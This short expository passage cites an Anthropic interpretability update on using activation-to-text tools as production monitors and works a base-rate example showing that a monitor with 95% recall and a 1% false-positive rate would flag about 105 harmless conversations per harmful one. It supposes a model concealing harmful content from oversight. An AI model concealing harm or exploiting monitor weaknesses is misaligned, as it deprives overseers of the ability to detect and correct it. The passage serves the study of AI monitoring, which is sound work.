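In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that tools for translating internal activity into text are nevertheless forming the basis of monitors that the company runs in production, though his team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That role would be demanding even for an accurate monitor. Suppose that a model conceals something harmful in 100 of a million conversations, and that a monitor flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It will flag 95 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, and miss five. Such a monitor is useful for choosing which conversations to examine more closely, but if it blocked everything it flagged, it would stop about 105 harmless conversations for each harmful one.
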